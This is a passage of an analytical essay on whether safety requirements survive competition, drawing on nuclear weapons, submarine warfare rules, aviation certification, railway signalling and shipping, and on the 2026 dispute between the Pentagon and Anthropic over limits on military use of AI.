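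This case is the closest so far to the competitive objection. Rivalry with the Soviet Union made range and numbers valuable, and the Navy gave up a safety feature rather than accept a fairly small loss of either. But the armed forces also neglected safety measures that reduced performance very little. In 1972, a government laboratory developed an electrical system to prevent accidental arming. The panel called it relatively simple and inexpensive, but by 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had it.

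One weapon without it was the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers standing ready for take-off. Officials had heard warnings about the missile since 1974, but the Air Force did not remove it from those bombers until June 1990, after the concern became public. The panel pointed to weak oversight and to budgets that favored new weapons over improvements to old ones. Competition with the Soviet Union probably influenced those budgets too, but the designers did not face a hard choice between safety and range.

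### Submarines and merchant crews

The 1936 London Protocol, a treaty on submarine warfare, differs from the other cases because it restricted how navies used a weapon and did not require evidence that the weapon was safe. It is still a useful comparison because it protected outsiders but directly reduced military performance, and countries had to decide whether to obey it while at war.

The protocol repeated rules from a 1930 naval treaty. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted only if land or another ship was close enough to keep the people in them safe in the weather at the time. The rules made an exception for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. By 1939 more than 40 states had accepted them, including Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States.

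Obeying these rules took away most of a submarine's advantage. Submarines of the period were small, slow and fragile, and depended on surprise. To stop and search a ship, a submarine had to surface and wait within range of any gun the ship carried, and a single hit could leave it unable to dive. It had few men to spare for sailing a captured ship to port and hardly any room for survivors. A cruiser could follow the same rules at far less risk.

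Germany's submarines began the Second World War under orders to follow the rules. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 nevertheless torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's commander said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Britain put guns on its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, from October, told them to ram submarines if they could. These measures were understandable ways to protect the crews, but they also made it more dangerous for a submarine to stop a ship and gave Germany grounds to argue that British merchant ships were taking part in the fighting.

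Germany loosened its orders step by step that autumn, for instance by allowing attacks on ships that used their radios. In August 1940 it declared it would sink ships on sight in a large area around Britain. Britain had announced a similar policy in May for the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, without going through these stages. The historian Joel Holwitt showed in *Execute against Japan* (2009) that American naval leaders had been planning this before the attack, so the order was not simply retaliation.

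An incident in 1942 shows how hard it had become for a crew to show restraint on its own. The German submarine U-156 sank the British liner *Laconia*, and its commander then learned that the ship had been carrying civilians and Italian prisoners of war. He began a rescue, broadcast his position and promised not to attack any ship that came to help. An American bomber attacked the submarine while it had survivors on board and lifeboats in tow. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of Germany's submarines, then ordered crews to stop rescuing survivors.

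After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations, citing the British order for the Skagerrak and the American campaign in the Pacific. The Allies had done much the same thing, and nobody was punished for breaking the submarine rules.

Military competition was clearly the main cause in this case, but some navies were readier to break the rules than others. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that each navy's culture affected how ready it was. German commanders saw submarine attacks on trade as central to their strategy and pressed for permission to use them freely. British commanders focused mainly on battleships and had given less thought to using submarines in this way.

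### Exceptions, rivals and victims

| Case | How the requirement gave way | Main competitor | Who would suffer in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Buyers waived the higher classes, and policy settled on C2 | Makers of cheaper and newer computers | The state, and people whose safety depended on its secrets |
| Def Stan 00-55 | The ministry withdrew it and later revived it | Other contractors | Service personnel and bystanders |
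| W88 | The Navy used an exception in the agreement | The Soviet Union | Sailors, dock workers and people living near the bases |
| Submarine rules | Governments widened the exceptions, then ignored the rules | The enemy in a war | Merchant crews and passengers |

Exceptions did the most damage when the people who wanted them could also approve them. Procurement officials waived security requirements for systems they were buying themselves. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the military service that would use a nuclear weapon always chaired the two main groups working on that weapon's safety, and that most of the groups' members usually reported to that service. The panel wanted the Energy Department's representative to chair the council that oversaw nuclear weapons whenever it discussed safety. An independent decision-maker might still have approved some exceptions, since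 the Navy's case for the W88 was reasonable in 1983. But the agreement set no date for reviewing the exception. If it had expired after ten years, the Navy would have had to defend it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

A military rival mattered in only two of the four cases. With the W88 and the submarine rules, armed forces gave up safety for an advantage over an enemy, as the competitive objection predicts. The submarine rules took away most of a weapon's value, while insensitive explosive would have reduced the Navy's warheads by one in eight, so the amount of lost performance does not explain why they did so. The Orange Book and Def Stan 00-55 ran into trouble without any pressure from an enemy because suppliers and buyers found them costly or inconvenient. An assurable AI system could fail in the same way if it is out of date when it goes on sale or if its users find it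 too awkward.

In all four cases, the people who made the decision would have borne little of the harm, so the risk gave them little reason to choose differently. A procurement official who bought an insecure computer was unlikely to suffer personally if a spy used it years later, and most of the officials who chose the W88's explosive did not live near a submarine base.

Britain and Germany both had merchant sailors at sea, so fear of retaliation could in principle have protected crews, but Britain was more exposed. It depended on imports and had thousands of merchant ships, while its navy had driven most German shipping off the oceans early in the war. Germany therefore had much to gain by breaking the rules and few merchant crews that Britain could attack in return.

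## Where have safety carve-outs held, and why?

Aircraft manufacturers have competed fiercely for decades without abandoning the rules for safety-critical software. Their record is the best evidence against the competitive objection, and railway signalling and merchant shipping provide more. These cases are hand-picked, as are the Orange Book and the W88.

### No certificate, no sale

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. The most influential regulators are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both require the manufacturer to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours.

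Boeing needs EASA's approval to sell in Europe, and Airbus needs the FAA's to sell in the United States, so a lenient regulator at home would do little for either company. In the two-player contest described earlier, a player gained 5 by using the riskier system. Certification removes that gain because a manufacturer earns nothing from an uncertified airliner.

Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so certification relies heavily on how engineers develop it. They assign each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst harm its failure could cause. At level A, they must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

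Competitors also have to learn from one another's accidents. US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) credits aviation's safety record to institutions that respond to one operator's failure by requiring changes from every operator. Because every airline has to make the same changes, none can gain an advantage by delaying them.

### Hunt's interviews

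Will Hunt's 2020 report, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI carelessly, using interviews with practitioners and an analysis of the industry's use of automation. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety, and preliminary signs of "a gentle race to the top". Companies were using AI for maintenance, route planning and advice but keeping it out of flight control, even though airlines' thin profit margins gave them a strong reason to cut costs.

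The industry also discourages companies from competing on safety. Airbus once ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, and withdrew it after many airlines objected. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so all airlines want to protect the industry's reputation. But a manufacturer that can't advertise better safety has little commercial reason to exceed safety standards, so it is mostly up to regulators to raise them.

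Hunt relied on interviews, which can't show how often companies chose speed over safety. People who work in aviation also have reason to describe their industry as careful. Few companies had an AI system ready for flight control, so hardly any had faced the temptation to put speed first.

In Fortune (2020), Hunt gave another explanation for their restraint. Aircraft certification examines every possible input and output, which doesn't work for models that may react differently to tiny changes in input. Andy Taylor, an air traffic controller at NATS, wanted AI to report when an aircraft had cleared the runway, but there were no requirements he could design it to meet. Manufacturers hesitated to invest in products that later rules might exclude.

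In aviation, the lack of a rule works much like a ban because the applicant has to prove that a system is safe, whereas anyone may sell most other software if no rule covers it. Hunt's study is better evidence that aviation's default is effective than that aviation companies have good intentions.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

Regulators have since begun to write the missing rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if engineers train the model on labelled examples before it enters service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA also says that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in use.

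The FAA works case by case and is starting with low-risk functions. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Machine learning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | EASA excludes it for now, and no joint standard covers it |
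| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Same as level A |
| C | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | A draft joint standard covers it |
| D | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | The draft covers it, and the FAA has agreed a method for Collins' altitude adviser |

(Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety.)

One reason for the exclusion is that the usual tests reveal little about a neural network. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), existing methods have worked up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs, but higher levels need new methods,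 which researchers are working on. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* develops a safety argument for a level A neural network.

These limits amount to a working safety carve-out, keeping trained models out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft while allowing them in less critical ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, worry that differences between the FAA and EASA could mean certifying everything twice. They advise companies to design components that can meet the stricter requirements of the two. The differences could also, in theory, tempt manufacturers to use the more lenient regulator, but this worries Bezzecchi and colleagues less.

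The joint standard was due to be published in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EASA (2026) has drafted guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human present. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve systems that carry out actions themselves, even ones a human can override, until at least 2035.

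Competition has hardly tested this carve-out, because trained models don't yet seem to offer an advantage in flight control that would win orders. The carve-out also depends on the regulator being independent of the user. A new Boeing aircraft needs approval from a regulator outside the company, but the FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so it assesses tools for its own use. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that members of the House transportation committee wanted government auditors to review how the agency had assessed the tool's risks. Their request doesn't show that the assessment was poor.

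### The Boeing 737 MAX

However, Boeing did much of the checking of its own aircraft, and the 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken a certification system from within. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that its new engines would cut fuel use by about 15%. In July 2011, American Airlines announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, but within six weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737, which it could deliver sooner.

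Airlines wanted their pilots to switch between the old and new 737s with very little training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. But the new 737's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing also raised the maximum amount that MCAS could move the tail surface at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

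The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf because it doesn't have enough specialists to check them all. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within a few seconds. In 2020, a House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

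Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency still let it fly while Boeing worked on the software. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) describes this as Boeing putting profit ahead of safety. It also says that Boeing pleaded guilty to fraud, but a judge rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, and the case ended in November 2025 without a conviction.

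Boeing's failure was closer to secret defection, because it never openly challenged the safety standard and the people responsible for enforcing the standard didn't have the information they needed. A safer design would also have sacrificed little performance, since the second sensor was already on the aircraft and the corrected MCAS compares readings from both. But Boeing stood to lose its promise of minimal training.

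The punishment was severe but came only after people had died. China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. EASA, which had relied on much of the FAA's original work, did its own review before allowing the aircraft back. Pilots now need simulator training to fly it. By January 2020, Boeing put its costs at more than $18 billion. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

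Some of the pressure has returned. The 2020 law set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. When two versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. In 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill that would speed up certification of electric air taxis and similar aircraft and require FAA guidance on delegation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026). Clearer deadlines need not make aircraft less safe, but the MAX is a reason to look closely at any further delegation.

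### Proven software on the Paris Metro

Railway signalling is the best example of mathematically proven software that sold well. By the 1980s, RER line A, a busy railway across Paris, could not carry enough trains. A new control system, SACEM, entered service in 1989 and cut the shortest interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two. The line could then carry 30 trains an hour instead of 24, without the expense of a second tunnel. Trains can run that close together only if the operator trusts the software that keeps them apart. Engineers used mathematical proof to help establish that trust, so the safety work made the extra capacity possible.

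The driverless Metro line 14 followed in 1998. Its engineers used the B method, in which they wrote a mathematical specification, turned it into a program in small steps and proved that each step preserved the required properties. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, later reported that the safety-critical software came to 86,000 lines of code and needed 27,800 proofs. A computer found about 92% of them, and people completed the rest in only 7.1 person-months.

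That is very little compared with the 20 person-years behind seL4's 8,700 lines, but it leaves out the work of writing the mathematical models, and the proof didn't cover the final translation into ordinary code. Signalling is also an easier problem. Trains move along a known track, and the software can usually make them safe by stopping them, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

Siemens, which took over line 14's supplier, and its competitor Alstom both later sold systems built with the B method to other cities. No law forced them to, and the European railway software standard of the time strongly recommended formal methods for the most critical functions but did not require them. Their customers had good reason to pay for reliability, because they would run the equipment for decades and take the blame for a collision. The suppliers could also reuse their tools and models from one city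 to the next, while Honeywell had no such market for SCOMP.

Metro operators in different cities don't compete for passengers, though, so this case shows that proof can survive competition between suppliers, but not that it would survive competition between users.

### Inspections in port

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country, the flag state, is responsible for enforcing international safety rules on board. Because registries compete for fees, some have an incentive to be lax. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Each authority inspects foreign ships in its own ports and can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. A ship with repeated detentions can lose access to the whole region's ports.

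Inspectors under the agreement now carry out about 17,000 inspections a year. About 4% of inspections in 2023 and 2024 led to the ship being detained, compared with roughly 9.5% in 2000. The fall suggests that ships have become safer, but the rate also depends on which ships inspectors choose. They aim to inspect the riskiest ships every five or six months and the safest only every two or three years.

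Frequent inspections can make it unprofitable to neglect a ship. Suppose an owner saves $150,000 a year by skipping maintenance, and a detention costs $200,000 in repairs and lost business. If inspectors visit twice a year and have a 60% chance of detaining the ship each time, the expected cost is $240,000 a year, which exceeds the savings. Registries also face pressure, because a flag's bad record brings more inspections for its other ships. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that this kind of exclusion has produced a race to the middle, in which lax registries improve without matching the strictest.

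Port inspectors can do little about a ship that doesn't need their ports. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of mostly old tankers has carried Russian oil to buyers elsewhere, often under obscure or false flags. Some of these tankers pass close to European coasts, so an accident could harm the countries whose inspectors they avoid.

### How twin-engine aircraft won the right to cross oceans

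Rules can also last because regulators relax them for good reasons. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s, and two engines burn less fuel than three or four. In 1985 the FAA let TWA fly its Boeing 767s up to 90 minutes from an airport. It soon extended this to 120 minutes, and by the end of 1988 it allowed 180.

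Airlines had to provide evidence for each extension of how far twin-engine planes could fly from a diversion airport. To fly up to 120 minutes away, the engine type could average no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 hours of running. For 180 minutes, the limit was 0.02.

These rates are high enough to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours takes about 150,000 failure-free engine hours, by the formula in the first section. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would accumulate those hours in five months.

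The much smaller chance of losing both engines then follows from a calculation. On a ten-hour flight at the 180-minute limit:

- chance that either engine fails: 20 engine hours × 0.00002 = 0.0004
- chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion: 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006
- chance of both: 0.0004 × 0.00006, or about 1 in 40 million flights.

Modern engines do much better than the limit. But the calculation assumes that engines fail independently, and a maintenance mistake can make them fail together. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three stopped in flight, but the crew restarted one and landed safely. The rules for long twin-engine flights therefore limit when the same mechanic can do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

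This relaxation was justified because the FAA changed how it controlled a risk without accepting a larger one, and it judged the evidence before acting. Regulators could also reverse the decision. When some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787 developed problems in 2018, regulators cut the affected aircraft's limit from 330 minutes to 140.

A rule erodes when it is relaxed without such evidence, usually because the people who benefit can approve the change or hide it. The W88's open-ended exception and Congress' exemption for the two MAX versions both fall somewhere between erosion and a change justified by evidence. The MAX exemption was prompted by a missed deadline rather than proof that the older alerting system was just as safe, but Congress did require other improvements in return.

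EASA may soon face the same question with AI. EASA (2026) says AI "cannot lower safety expectations". But according to an unsigned article, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's draft guidance would let an AI system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a special EASA board would judge each case. This could work like the rules for twin-engine aircraft if the board requires manufacturers to show the safety benefit with measurements from service. Accepting a manufacturer's forecast instead would be much riskier.

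### What enemies lack

In aviation and shipping, authorities that don't compete with the companies control access to something those companies need, such as a market or a port. The same rule applies to every competitor that wants access, so obeying it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. A metro operator has similar power over its suppliers. The regulated companies also expect to operate for decades, so they have future business to lose.

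Failures in these industries are hard to hide because investigators examine crashes and publish their findings, and inspectors can board ships. The assured product also works well enough that customers rarely want an unassured one, and on RER line A it worked better.

Two hostile states lack most of these conditions. No regulator can stop an air force from using an uncertified system over enemy territory, and the shadow fleet shows how quickly a rule weakens once an actor no longer needs access. Armed forces conceal their capabilities and accidents, so a rival cannot confirm that they are complying or learn from their mistakes. Trade penalties matter less to a government that fears losing a war, and may have no effect if the two sides have already stopped trading.

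*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the use of general-purpose AI models in national security is "poised for a race to the bottom". Yet Hunt found even more caution about automation in military avionics than in civil aviation. One likely reason is that faulty flight software can kill an air force's own pilots, which isn't true of every military use of AI.

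## Would armed forces accept a weaker system that they can assure?

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI a race and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

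An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers or users intend. In the two-player contest described earlier, defecting pays when gV, the value of the extra chance of winning, exceeds pD, the player's own expected loss from accidents. Hegseth in effect asserted this inequality for military AI as a whole. He gave no estimate of either quantity, and which one is larger could easily differ between a missile interceptor and a program that sorts satellite photographs.

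### What the memorandum would do to a carve-out

Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. If one copy of a model ran for all 720 of those hours without failing, the formula in the first section would support only a claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 240 hours. Ten thousand copies running that long without a failure would improve this to once in 2.4 million hours, but only if the tests matched real combat. Evaluators would have longer if the developer gave them the model before its release, though hardly the five years that Blacker, the military network security system, spent in evaluation.

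The purchasing criterion may hurt assurable systems more than the 30-day deadline does, because a supplier whose assured product stays the same for years would score badly on it. However, Hegseth also required AI systems to be made of parts that the military can replace quickly. Engineers could therefore swap the frontier model every month and leave an assured guard around it unchanged, so the deadline is compatible with some carve-outs.

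Hegseth also ordered a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of possible "blockers" includes testing, evaluation and certification, along with contracting and hiring. Successive waivers could therefore eliminate a carve-out that existed only in Pentagon policy. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving. As with the W88 warhead, people who want an exception could have a large say in granting it.

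Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services also had to allow "any lawful use". A supplier that accepts this term can no longer enforce its own carve-out. Congress still can, because a use that breaks a statute isn't lawful. Given the waiver board and this contract term, legislation is the only secure way left to establish a carve-out on American military AI.

Officials have beaten the 30-day deadline at least once. An official said the Pentagon integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ordinary staff have more limited tools. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who can't build agents on the military's own AI platform but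 does four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with Claude.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and by early 2026 it wanted the right to use it for every lawful purpose. Officials say Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that months of talks reduced these to two. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, or for fully autonomous weapons without ultimate human control. Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't tell the government how to use the missiles it makes.

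On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic, suggests the last obstacle was surveillance rather than weapons. The Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial data about Americans in bulk, including their locations and browsing histories, and refused to promise it wouldn't.

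On Friday afternoon, while the two sides were still negotiating, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder. When the deadline passed without an agreement, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before used against an American firm. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) reported that he also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, although federal agencies could keep using Claude for another six months. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

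Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In Washington, appeal judges refused in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

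The Air Force gave contractors contradictory orders while the courts deliberated. In mid-July, it told many of its biggest suppliers to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month, it told them they didn't have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official described the second message as temporary.

On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

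On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data, had moved months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that staff were still using it around the end of September, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it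 had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

The Pentagon was therefore willing, in wartime, to lose a tool that some of its staff considered critical in order to avoid a supplier's limits. This is some evidence that armed forces will give up performance for control. But the loss in performance was probably small, because the replacements were also frontier models, and Michael said users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He thought the Pentagon's real mistake had been to depend on one model, which might have fallen behind the frontier. An official who worries about being a few months behind is unlikely to welcome a deliberately weaker system.

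### Mythos and "unilateral disarmament"

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 40 organisations. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* summarises an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was already using the model.

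The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a June Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers on site. The ban on Anthropic exempted this work. In August, officials described the agency's use as experimental. The NSA was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Public reports therefore leave some doubt about whether the NSA has used Mythos in real attacks.

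A senior official who had recently left the government told The New York Times that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". One unnamed person's remark is weak evidence of policy, but the government's actions are consistent with it. The government had declared the supplier a risk to national security, but it still made an exception for the supplier's strongest model, in work where rivals compete directly. The Pentagon kept the ban for intelligence analysis and writing code, where other companies' models could replace Claude.

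DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, in June after the White House imposed limits. By late August, the agency's deputy director was seeking access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

The Pentagon's October statement mentioned no exception for the NSA, so the current status of the NSA's tests is uncertain. Two weeks later, 17 former national security officials asked the Washington court to reconsider its ruling. They pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos and warned that the designation would discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

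### Limits on use and limits on systems

Anthropic's two limits restricted what Claude could be used for, whereas a safety carve-out restricts which systems may be used for a given purpose. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon could not build a fully autonomous weapon with Claude, even if tests showed that Claude was perfectly reliable, but it could still build one with another company's model, however unreliable. Under a carve-out, the Pentagon could build the weapon with any company's system that met the required standard of assurance.

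The Pentagon could consistently reject the first kind of rule and accept the second. Hegseth's main complaint was that a company wanted to make decisions that belong to the government. His comparison with Raytheon doesn't count against assurance, since a missile maker has to show that its missiles work before the military buys them. The dispute is therefore much weaker evidence against carve-outs than it first appears.

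Reliability was still part of the argument. Amodei's public letter gave technical reasons for his position as well as constitutional and ethical ones. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. These are good reasons to keep a frontier model out of high-stakes work, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. The Pentagon worried that a model might refuse an order, and it did not ask the new suppliers to prove that their models would never make a disastrous mistake.

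On 8 July, the day Hegseth's 180 days ran out, OpenAI, one of those suppliers, stated that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last exclusion is close to a carve-out, because it would keep an unassured model from making the final decision where the stakes are highest. How much it restrains the Pentagon depends on what counts as an automated decision and on who checks. This limit is also hard to reconcile with a policy of accepting no limits except the law, unless officials believe that the law or their own rules already forbid these uses.

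### Weapons that have to work

Armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want assurance. Commanders can't plan around a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and their own troops are often the first to suffer. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A 2025 report on The Republic of Agora argues that officials could not responsibly authorise AI for a network of sensors and weapons unless they could predict its effects. It judged that the Pentagon was not on course to develop the tools for this.

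The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, contains some of what a carve-out would need. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and evidence that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. Both software and hardware must be tested, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive also requires retesting after a weapon is changed. If a weapon used a frontier model to choose targets, installing each new version within 30 days would mean retesting the weapon almost every month.

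Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Breaking Defense (2023) found no sign that this review had ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, so either none had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the directive. But Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, and to state the reason and how long the waiver should last, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Hegseth's board can't waive that duty, because it is in a statute.

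On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The same order makes "assurance" one of four pillars of national security policy on AI, which it describes as ensuring that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists faster adoption of frontier models as another pillar. Hegseth's memorandum puts speed ahead of assurance when the two conflict.

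The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. In early October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A larger autonomous arsenal would give officials more reason to approve weapons quickly, but it would also make an undetected fault more harmful to the force that owned them.

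### Software that suggests a target

Rules for weapons may miss the frontier models that are already used in war. The BBC's sources, cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, say that Maven's users fed intelligence to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets. Such a system doesn't fire weapons, and a person approves each strike. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updating the definitions, because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

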